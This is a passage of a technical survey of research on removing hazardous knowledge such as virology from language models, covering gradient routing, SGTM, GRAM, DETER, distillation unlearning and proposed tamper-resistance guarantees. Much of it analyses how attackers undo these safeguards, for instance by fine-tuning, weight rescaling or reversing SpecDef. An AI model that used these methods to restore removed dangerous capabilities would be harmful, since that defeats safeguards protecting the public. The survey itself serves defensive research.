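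In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on ordinary web text than on hazardous biology text, by 1.94 and 1.69 respectively. They then repaired the model on web text and tested it with a very weak attack, retraining it on two biology documents. The loss was still 0.18 higher on biology text but only 0.03 higher on web text. Excluding the 20 routed terms from the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than those terms.

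*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which separates the weights more strictly than gradient routing. Gradient routing blocked the training signal partway through the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights, and it left some layers free to learn from target text. SGTM computes every update normally and then cancels the unwanted ones. The main experiment reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) in each layer for target text.

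| Text | Reserved weights while the model predicts | Weights that the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | On | Reserved only |
| Labelled as benign | Off | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both |

Switching off the reserved weights on text labelled benign trains the rest of the network to work without them, as it must once they are deleted. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual, so a developer can label only the clearest cases.

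### Why unlabelled target text tends to stay in the reserved part

Unlabelled target text can update the ordinary weights, so one might expect it to teach them the target. A toy model shows why it teaches them less than it would in a filtered model. Suppose the network has to learn the number 1 and predicts a + b, where a comes from the ordinary weights and b from the reserved ones. Both start at zero, and each update is proportional to the remaining error,

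1 − a − b

Labelled target text raises only b, while unlabelled target text raises a and b equally. If the two kinds of text alternate in small steps, b is updated twice as often as a. Training ends with a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, so deleting the reserved weights leaves a third of what the network learned. With filtering, there are no reserved weights, and the unlabelled text raises a to 1.

The reserved weights reduce the error on unlabelled text, which leaves less for the ordinary weights to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In another experiment, they routed the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They saw no absorption in an older design in which only one module per layer takes part in each prediction.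 This fits the explanation, because a module that is switched off cannot reduce the error.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past the reserved weights. They trained models on English children's stories and Spanish translations, with Spanish as the target. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of the two:

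965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition. Measured leakage was lower in larger models, across sizes from 8 million to 64 million weights. But a model can learn much more than 0.7% of the ability from 0.7% of the tokens, because it learns fastest from its first examples.

Shilov and colleagues also compared the size of the updates. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, as expected from absorption. But the two languages produced updates of similar size in the ordinary weights. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates may also matter, so the explanation is still incomplete.

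### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Biology is harder to separate from other topics than Spanish is from English, because it overlaps with medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. For comparison, a weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. They also applied RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts internal activity, to a model trained on the full dataset.

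To test durability, they fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model had. The last two columns of the table show how much each method worsened the model's performance in other fields. A figure of 38% means the unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation, and a negative figure means the method improved the model.

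| Method | Biology tokens to recover, millions | Cost in related fields | Cost in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 | not given | not given |
| Weak filter | 85 | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 92 | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 92 | 38% | 5% |

SGTM was more selective than strict filtering but no more durable, since both had the same recovery budget. It preserved much more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science. Both filters improved general knowledge because the freed training time went to other articles, while SGTM had a 5% penalty (6% in the paper's main text).

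Undoing SGTM took 8% more biology tokens than undoing the weak filter, but SGTM did considerably more damage to the model's performance in related fields. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM offers the better trade-off because its biology loss is higher than the weak filter's at any given loss in related fields. That comparison is fair for training runs stopped at different points, but a developer comparing finished models would have to decide whether slightly more durability and weaker biology justify the extra damage in related fields.

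They also checked whether SGTM resisted fine-tuning only because its model was worse overall. When they stopped training the filtered models early, so that all the models began fine-tuning with similar general knowledge, SGTM took about as long to undo as weak filtering. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had only been hidden.

Recovery took 92 million tokens, about two thirds as many as the original collection had on biology (about 137 million, or 3.7% of the collection). But the models were too small for a useful test of dangerous capabilities, and all these results measure how well a model predicts text rather than what it can do.

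### Several targets in one model

A developer may want to give virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. SGTM could in principle supply both versions from one training run, one with the reserved weights and one without. In standard SGTM, however, the version with the reserved weights was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Loosening the separation reduced the penalty to 30% but made the removal slightly weaker than filtering.

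In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed a pretraining method, GRAM, to make capabilities removable. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every target domain. Text from a target domain always updates that domain's module but only sometimes updates the general weights. Updating the general weights less often separates the domain more strongly but reduces performance with the module in place. The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and targeted virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. By deleting different modules, Roland and colleagues approximated five separately filtered models with the compute needed to train one.

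The compute ratio measures how much of a capability remains, as the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. With accurate labels, GRAM removed the targets about as well as filtering did. When half the data had no labels, the ratio on removed targets was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Localisation clearly helped, but the GRAM model still predicted the target text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, so it had lost only part of the capability.

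When the labels were complete, a simpler method worked about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data, froze it and added a low-rank adapter for each target capability. The adapters interfered with one another when several were active. A developer who releases open weights and never needs the target capabilities could publish the filtered model without adapters.

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As size increased, the removed capability fell further behind the ordinary model's, although Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. Fine-tuning also recovered proportionally less in larger models, but the attack used only about half a million tokens at every size, so it became a smaller share of training. Nobody continued the attack until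 the capability returned, so it is unknown how much fine-tuning that would take. The effect of later training, such as turning the model into an assistant, is also unknown. GRAM has not been applied to any production model, and Anthropic, which worked on it with the company AE Studio, says "we're not sure it ever will be".

Separate modules would be impractical for millions of targets. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own combination of neurons from a shared pool. In each layer, 500 neurons work on every article, and another 100 come from a pool of 8,000, chosen by a random-number generator that starts from the article's title. Any two articles share on average

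100 × (100 / 8,000) = 1.25

of these pool neurons. A fact that appears in only one article tends to settle in that article's neurons, because other articles rarely overwrite them, while the 500 shared neurons receive competing updates from everything else. Facts that appear in many articles settle in the shared neurons.

In a model with one billion weights, switching off the neurons tied to one article removed the facts unique to that article and preserved those it shared with others. In a separate model, after the neurons for the Harry Potter books were switched off, relearning the books took about as long as teaching them to a model that had never seen them. Fine-tuning undid the effect of NPO, an ordinary unlearning method, within ten steps.

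In these tests, the unwanted neurons were switched off but still present. Anyone with the weights and the title could switch them on again, so a developer of an open model would have to erase them. Ghosal and colleagues describe how to do this, but in their main tests they activate the neurons of the most similar source instead. The method can remove only sources that the developer defined before training. A capability like weapon design may draw on thousands of articles, including many needed for harmless work.

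### Training against the target

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses target text as a negative example throughout pretraining, whereas localisation gives target knowledge a place in the model. DETER ranks documents by medical content and filters out the most medical ones, which make up 20% of the collection's tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it performs one step of gradient ascent on text from the most medical quarter of the removed material, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. These extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

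Gradient ascent alone ruins language models, but here 50 steps of ordinary training follow each step of ascent and repair most of the harm to other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi compared six methods more elaborate than this one for suppressing medical text in a small model, and none balanced general ability and resistance to fine-tuning better.

Modern training algorithms keep running averages of past updates and use them to set the next one. If ordinary training and suppression share these averages, each distorts the other. In a model with 113 million weights, sharing the averages raised the loss on biology by 25.6, while keeping them separate raised it by only 0.57. Sharing also made medicine look far more thoroughly suppressed, but nearly all of the extra suppression disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

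To measure durability, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The last column of the table compares the fine-tuning budget this required with the length of pretraining, at 20 tokens per weight. The ratios use unrounded budgets.

| Weights, millions | Filtering, million tokens | DETER, million tokens | Ratio | DETER's budget as a share of pretraining |
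|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 0.017% |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.1 | 0.010% |
| 521 | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.5 | 0.015% |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.4 | 0.010% |

For the largest model, the share is

2.09 million / (20 × 1,030 million) = 2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.01%

DETER's advantage over filtering is large and grows with model size, but the training needed to undo DETER doesn't grow as a share of pretraining. From the smallest model to the largest, that training grew about fivefold while pretraining grew ninefold. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, undoing DETER in the largest model takes about 0.013 exaFLOPs, which would cost about four cents at the computing price in Maiwald and colleagues' study of protein models.

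The budget probably understates how long it takes to recover medical knowledge. The unfiltered model learned mostly from educational web pages, while the fine-tuned models are trained on the same kind of paper used in the test. They can improve by picking up the style of medical papers before relearning much medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to about 16 million tokens, the model trained with DETER still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one. The two studies' different tests may also help explain why Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia models needed tens of millions of tokens, so the budgets shouldn't be compared directly.

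Biology, the most closely related subject tested, suffered some additional harm. For the largest models, the next table shows the increase in loss on correct exam answers relative to the unfiltered model. Token filtering hides individual medical words, and RMU was applied to the filtered model.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
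| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Filtering and RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

In the largest model, adding suppression to filtering was highly selective, raising the loss by 2.82 in medicine and only 0.15 in biology. In the smallest model, it raised the biology loss by 0.52, so larger models seem to separate the subjects better. But Glarou and Jaggi also used gentler suppression in the largest model, which may explain some of the improvement.

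Choosing when to start suppression involves a similar trade-off. In the model with 521 million weights, starting 60% of the way through pretraining raised the recovery budget from 13.5 to 16 times that of filtering, but it also raised the loss on biology from 0.70 to 1.02. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network needs time to develop separate representations of medicine and neighbouring fields, and that larger networks may do so earlier.

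They pretrained each model only once and acknowledge that the trend may not continue in larger models or apply to hazardous subjects. They also did not vary the quality of the classifier, which matters more here than in ordinary filtering. If the classifier mislabels a useful biology paper as medical, filtering only leaves the paper out of training, while suppression trains the model to be worse at its contents.

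### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether it could also produce a student that lacks the knowledge unlearning had only suppressed in the teacher.

The researchers began with an ideal case. One model with 100 million weights learned English and Korean, and another learned only English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one on both English and Korean text until their predictions were almost the same. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to imitate the English model in the same way. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The same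 thing happened when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

So a model can keep its knowledge even after it learns to perfectly imitate a model that lacks it. As with concept erasure in image models, the training error is zero once the predictions match, whether or not the hidden knowledge is gone. A student with random weights starts without that knowledge and can acquire it only if the teacher's predictions reveal it.

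Suppose a teacher model gave the correct next word in a Korean sentence a probability of 60%, and unlearning then made all words equally likely. A student model trained to copy those predictions learns nothing about which word is correct, even if the teacher's inner layers still encode it. But if the correct word keeps a probability of 3% while each alternative has 1%, the student can learn to prefer it too. Distillation therefore depends on thoroughly suppressing the capability in the teacher's predictions, although that suppression need not be durable.

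Lee and colleagues tested this with teacher models produced by three unlearning methods. Distillation made all three methods more resistant to fine-tuning, in some cases nearly as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic test. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for MaxEnt, a method that spreads the model's predictions evenly across all tokens. The RMU teacher was also worse at the arithmetic it was supposed to keep.

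Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To save computation, Lee and colleagues developed a version called UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_teacher + α·β·N

Here θ stands for the weights, N for random numbers, α for the amount of damage and β for the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of −0.20 give

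0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.20 − 0.012 = 0.188

Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues likewise found that α mattered much more than β. They then distil until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on what it should keep, or has trained once on all the pretraining data. More damage makes the removal more durable but takes longer to repair.

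At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. This is in addition to the computation used to train the original model, so using UNDO only to remove a capability takes a lot of computation. A company that was already going to distil its model could add the unlearning step with little extra computation. Unlearning required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because distillation can use unlabelled text.

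The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights, after it had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. The researchers think the student was undertrained, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining collection contained. A large company could train it for much longer, but nobody has shown that this would restore the lost ability while keeping the removal durable. Even if it did, distillation is meant only to match the durability of perfect filtering.

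## Does removing the information guarantee that relearning is slow?

Researchers often treat fast recovery as proof that information was suppressed rather than removed, because they expect a model that never held the information to take longer to learn it than one that suppresses it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model that was edited to stop stating a memorised secret but stated it again after a single step of training on it. The paper takes this as a sign that the edit had not removed the secret, and a probe of the model's internal activity supported that reading.

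In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues showed that the amount of information left in a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. With such a guarantee, a developer could measure what remained in the model at release and promise a minimum recovery budget without trying every attack.

### Measuring what a model reveals

Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Y is the right answer to a question and Z is the model's internal activity, then

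I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing Z and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A question with four equally likely answers has two bits of uncertainty. If the activity narrows the choice to two, one bit remains and the mutual information is one bit. If all four answers stay equally likely, the mutual information is zero, and no probe can do better than guessing.

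Rosati and colleagues use this quantity for unlearning. For filtering, they measure how much information the final weights contain about a randomly drawn set of harmful examples. If the filter removes every one, the weights don't depend on them and this mutual information is zero. But the measure covers only the examples that were drawn, so it would be zero even if the model has learned much of the same subject from harmless text.

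### Same outputs, different learning

Two sets of weights can compute the same function and still respond differently to training. A simple example is a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is their product ab. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose the output is 1 and an attacker wants it to be 2. With a loss of ½(ab − 2)² and a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives

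new a = a + 0.1 · (2 − ab) · b

new b = b + 0.1 · (2 − ab) · a

Each weight moves in proportion to the other one, so the balance between them matters.

| Weights at release (a, b) | Output at release | Weights after one step | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 2, 0.5 | 1 | 2.05, 0.7 | 1.435 |
| 10, 0.1 | 1 | 10.01, 1.1 | 11.011 |

The second model makes about twice as much progress as the first. The third overshoots and ends further from 2 than it began, so its user would have to choose a much smaller step.

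Large language models contain many pairs of weight matrices that a user can rescale against each other in this way. Rescaling doesn't change what the model computes, so it doesn't change how much the model reveals. A guarantee based only on information must therefore give the same minimum number of steps for every rescaled version. That minimum can't exceed the number of steps the fastest version needs, and an attacker can switch to that version before starting.

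### When the harmful example came

The opposite can also happen with a single set of training data. Rosati and colleagues consider a model with one weight, θ, which is also its output. θ starts at zero, and the model is trained on one harmful example, whose label Y is either +1 or −1, and several safe examples labelled 0. Each training step moves θ a fixed fraction of the way towards the current example's label.

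With five examples and a fraction of one half, θ ends at 0.5Y if the harmful example comes last. If it comes first, θ moves to 0.5Y and the four safe examples then each halve it, leaving about 0.03Y. In both cases the sign of θ gives Y, so the weight holds the full one bit of information.

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes on the harmful example until θ is within 0.1 of Y, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance. This takes 8 steps if the example had come last and 11 if it had come first. A model that was never trained on the example starts at zero and also needs 11. So a model that still has all of the information can take as many steps to reach this point as a model that never had it.

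The difference in this example comes from how far the model starts from the answer. The tiny trace counts as information only because the example assumes perfect precision, and rounding could erase it. Rosati and colleagues also moved a block of training on a particular task to different points in the training of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. They didn't measure the information in those models, so the result supports the effect of order but not the claim that the information stayed equal.

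### No information, one step

Their most direct counterexample also uses a model with a single weight, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer is X itself, and the model outputs aX. The model is released with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one gradient descent step of size 1 sets a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

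Perfect filtering can produce the same model. Suppose the model has another weight for harmless work, and training on safe data changes only that weight. The weights are then also independent of the harmful data, and recovery still takes one step.

Recovery is so fast because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. The analogous worry about a language model is that general biology gives it nearly everything it needs for the dangerous part. How the capability is removed also matters, as a model with two weights shows. If the model has weights (a, b) and outputs abX, then (0, 1) and (0, 0) both produce zero, which contains no information about X. Gradient descent recovers the task completely in one step of size 1 from (0, 1), but it never moves from (0, 0) because both gradients are zero there, although an attacker could nudge one weight first.

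Rosati and colleagues built a larger version by adding a small module to Pythia-160M for sorting news articles. The module initially gave the same output for every article, so its output contained no information about the categories. With the signal entering the module at full strength, it typically reached 70% accuracy after one training step. With the signal reduced to a fiftieth, it took 306 steps, and at a hundredth it didn't reach 70% within 500. The outputs before training were identical in every case. The slowness was also easy to remove, because a higher learning rate exactly compensates for the weaker signal.

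In another experiment, a small model, BERT-Tiny, was made to unlearn two news categories, and it then took about 252 steps to relearn them. A copy that had never been trained on those categories learned them in only about 75 steps, although it should have been slower if lacking the information makes learning slow. The comparison isn't clean, because the copy was also much worse at the other categories. Rescaling one unlearned model cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25 without changing its outputs.

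These examples refute a universal guarantee, but they are weak evidence of how fast recovery usually is. In the one-step example, the attacker has to supply a single number, whereas restoring expert knowledge would require fine-tuning data containing many facts. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much predictive information a model absorbs from such data, which could help distinguish drawing out a hidden ability from teaching a new one. But one training step on a large batch can deliver a lot of information. Removing information therefore seems to affect what data an attacker needs more than how many training steps.

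### Rescaling the *Deep Ignorance* models

Rosati and colleagues then tested the strongest evidence for filtering, the *Deep Ignorance* models, whose filtered versions had resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the one trained with the strong filter on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates, with three runs per condition. They also tested a rescaled version of each, which gave the same answers as the original before fine-tuning. Rescaling needed no extra training or data.

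| Model | Accuracy on training questions, % | Accuracy on held-out questions, % | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling erased the filtered model's apparent resistance. The last row also shows a problem with using speed to measure resistance. The slowed model had seen all the hazardous text, yet it learned more slowly than the filtered model and ended with a slightly lower held-out score.

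Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once one allows for rescaling. That goes further than their results. On held-out questions, which better measure knowledge that the model can use, the rescaled filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by 6 points. Rescaling had closed

(54.0 − 45.3) / (60.0 − 45.3) = 8.7 / 14.7

or 59% of the gap. There were only 100 held-out questions, so the remaining gap is itself uncertain.

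The comparison is also uneven. Rosati and colleagues sped up relearning in the filtered model but not in the unfiltered one, although an attacker could rescale either. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the version of each model that relearns fastest, but they didn't run one.

Training was also short, at 293 updates, or about 3% of the 10,000 steps in the original study. Fine-tuning in that study used hazardous text instead of multiple-choice questions, and a gap that closes early in one kind of training might persist in the other. The original study also had evidence that didn't depend on speed, because long training on encyclopedia text never brought the knowledge back. Rescaling adds no facts to the model, so it can't explain that result as easily.

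Finally, the exact relationship between rescaling and learning speed holds for plain gradient descent, but most people fine-tune with Adam or similar algorithms, which respond differently to rescaling. The choice of algorithm can decide the outcome of a test. In one comparison in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any of the unlearned models and Adafactor ruined all of them, so neither result showed which removal was more durable.

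Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from a more usual algorithm. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, they fine-tuned the filtered model with a variant of Adam and without rescaling. At the highest learning rate they tried, the model took about 126 steps to exceed 60% on WMDP-Bio. At a lower rate, it had reached only 48% after 510 steps. Nine unlearning methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B lasted between 20 and 66 steps at the highest rate. Filtering therefore still lasted two to six times as long, but part of that difference may reflect the different base model. The table of results doesn't include the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, which would have settled whether it does.

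The rescaling test is good evidence that slow relearning doesn't prove the information is missing, but weak evidence that filtering gives no resistance to relearning.

### What a guarantee would have to constrain

A guarantee that relearning is slow has to limit how much progress an attacker can make. Suppose a developer could prove that no single update lowers the loss on the target by more than 0.01. If the loss starts at 3 and the attacker needs to reach 2, recovery takes at least 100 updates. This is difficult to prove because the limit must hold at every set of weights the attacker might pass through, not only at the released ones, and for every step size and training algorithm the guarantee covers. It must also hold under rescaling. In Zloczower and colleagues' threat model, the attacker chooses the data, the training objective, the algorithm and the number of updates.

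Counting updates may not be enough either, because some updates cost far more than others. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define the cost of an attack as the computing time of the cheapest strategy that reaches a given performance. Any search for good settings counts towards it. If f is the original model, g the protected one and p the performance the attacker wants, protection by a factor κ means

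C(g → p) ≥ κ · C(f → p)

They exclude attackers who have the resources to train a comparable model from scratch or distil one from the protected model's outputs, since no change to the protected model's weights could stop them.

### Guarantees proposed in 2026

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues offer a guarantee based on the overshooting in the third row of the toy example. Their method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges the strongest effects of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the change, so the model's outputs stay the same. Ordinary fine-tuning then either diverges or needs steps too small to have any effect. At a high enough setting, fine-tuning broke the protected Llama model within about ten steps. When SpecDef protected an image model with nudity erased, none of 205 pictures showed nudity after fine-tuning, compared with 62 when IMMA was used.

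The guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't try to undo the protection. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can. If M is the largest factor by which any weight matrix stretches its input, an attacker willing to train a model k times larger can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

Tripling the model's size reduces a factor of a million to 100. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, undoing the protection took 4 to 10 times as many weights, depending on the protection's strength. At the strongest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The researchers conclude that methods of this kind can prevent accidents but can't provide security. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. Sakamoto and colleagues are even more pessimistic, arguing that an attacker who inspects the weights can reverse simple rescalings with negligible effort.

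*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* derives a lower bound on the loss that remains after t steps. It begins with the condition number κ, the ratio of largest to smallest curvature. A high κ doesn't guarantee slow training, though it is often taken to, because speed also depends on where training starts. With the loss ½(100u² + v²), where κ = 100, and a step size of 0.01, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step from u = 1 and v = 0, but takes 69 steps just to halve v from u = 0 and v = 1.

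For very small step sizes, the paper's bound has the form

L(t) − L* ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^t · (L(0) − L*) − G

where L* is the lowest possible loss and G grows with the size of the gradients along the attacker's path. With κ = 100, the first term keeps 37% of the excess loss after 100 steps. For the larger steps an attacker would prefer, the exponent becomes 3t and the figure drops to 5%. If the gradients are large, G can cancel the rest and leave no guarantee at all.

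The proof assumes that the loss surface curves upwards in every direction and that each training step uses all the attacker's data. Neither assumption is realistic for a large language model. The developer can make the gradients small near the released weights but can't control them throughout the attacker's fine-tuning. In tests, a model protected with the method, BECON, had a harmfulness score of 1% after 5 passes over the attacker's data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. The paper describes BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

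In another proposal, *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrain only 70% of the weights, then release all of them without revealing which ones they trained. They argue that one step of ordinary fine-tuning must raise the original pretraining loss by at least a constant times the square of the step size. Their argument assumes that the loss is nearly flat along the trained weights and curves upwards along the others.

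Even then, the argument has a gap, because their proof sketch includes another term, proportional to the step size η, that could be positive or negative. When η is 0.01, it is a hundred times larger than η², so a negative term could easily outweigh the predicted increase. Even if the pretraining loss did rise, the attacker could still have taught the model the new task. In their experiments, a small protected model still improved from 51% to 76% at judging the sentiment of sentences, compared with 83% for an unprotected one.

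Sakamoto and colleagues try to make each update require more memory. A model can discard its intermediate results while answering a question, but ordinary training has to store them to compute the gradients. They therefore replace certain blocks of the network with deep stacks of narrow layers that compute nearly the same outputs. They prove that the memory needed for ordinary fine-tuning rises at least in proportion to d/r, where d is the width of the model and r is the width of the narrow layers. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, that ratio is 64, but the proof doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

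The result assumes that both models need the same amount of fine-tuning data, that fine-tuning speed depends on how many examples fit in memory, and that the replaced blocks use most of that memory. The proof covers only the simplest attack, though Sakamoto and colleagues report that in experiments, none of the stronger attacks they tried made fine-tuning fast again. Fine-tuning is also slower for harmless users, and an attacker who recovered an ordinary model could share it with everyone else.

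*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers the strictest guarantee but depends on the strongest assumption. The method inserts a layer that passes information forwards but blocks the training signal from harmful examples. When the layer blocks an example exactly, the gradient reaching the earlier layers is zero, so those layers learn nothing from it however long training lasts. This requires that the attacker cannot remove, bypass, replace or retrain the layer, but anyone who downloads ordinary open weights can delete it. Enforcing the assumption would take something beyond the weights themselves, such as the encryption or hardware checks that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest for future work. Huang and colleagues also tested the method only against small attacks, with around 100 harmful examples.
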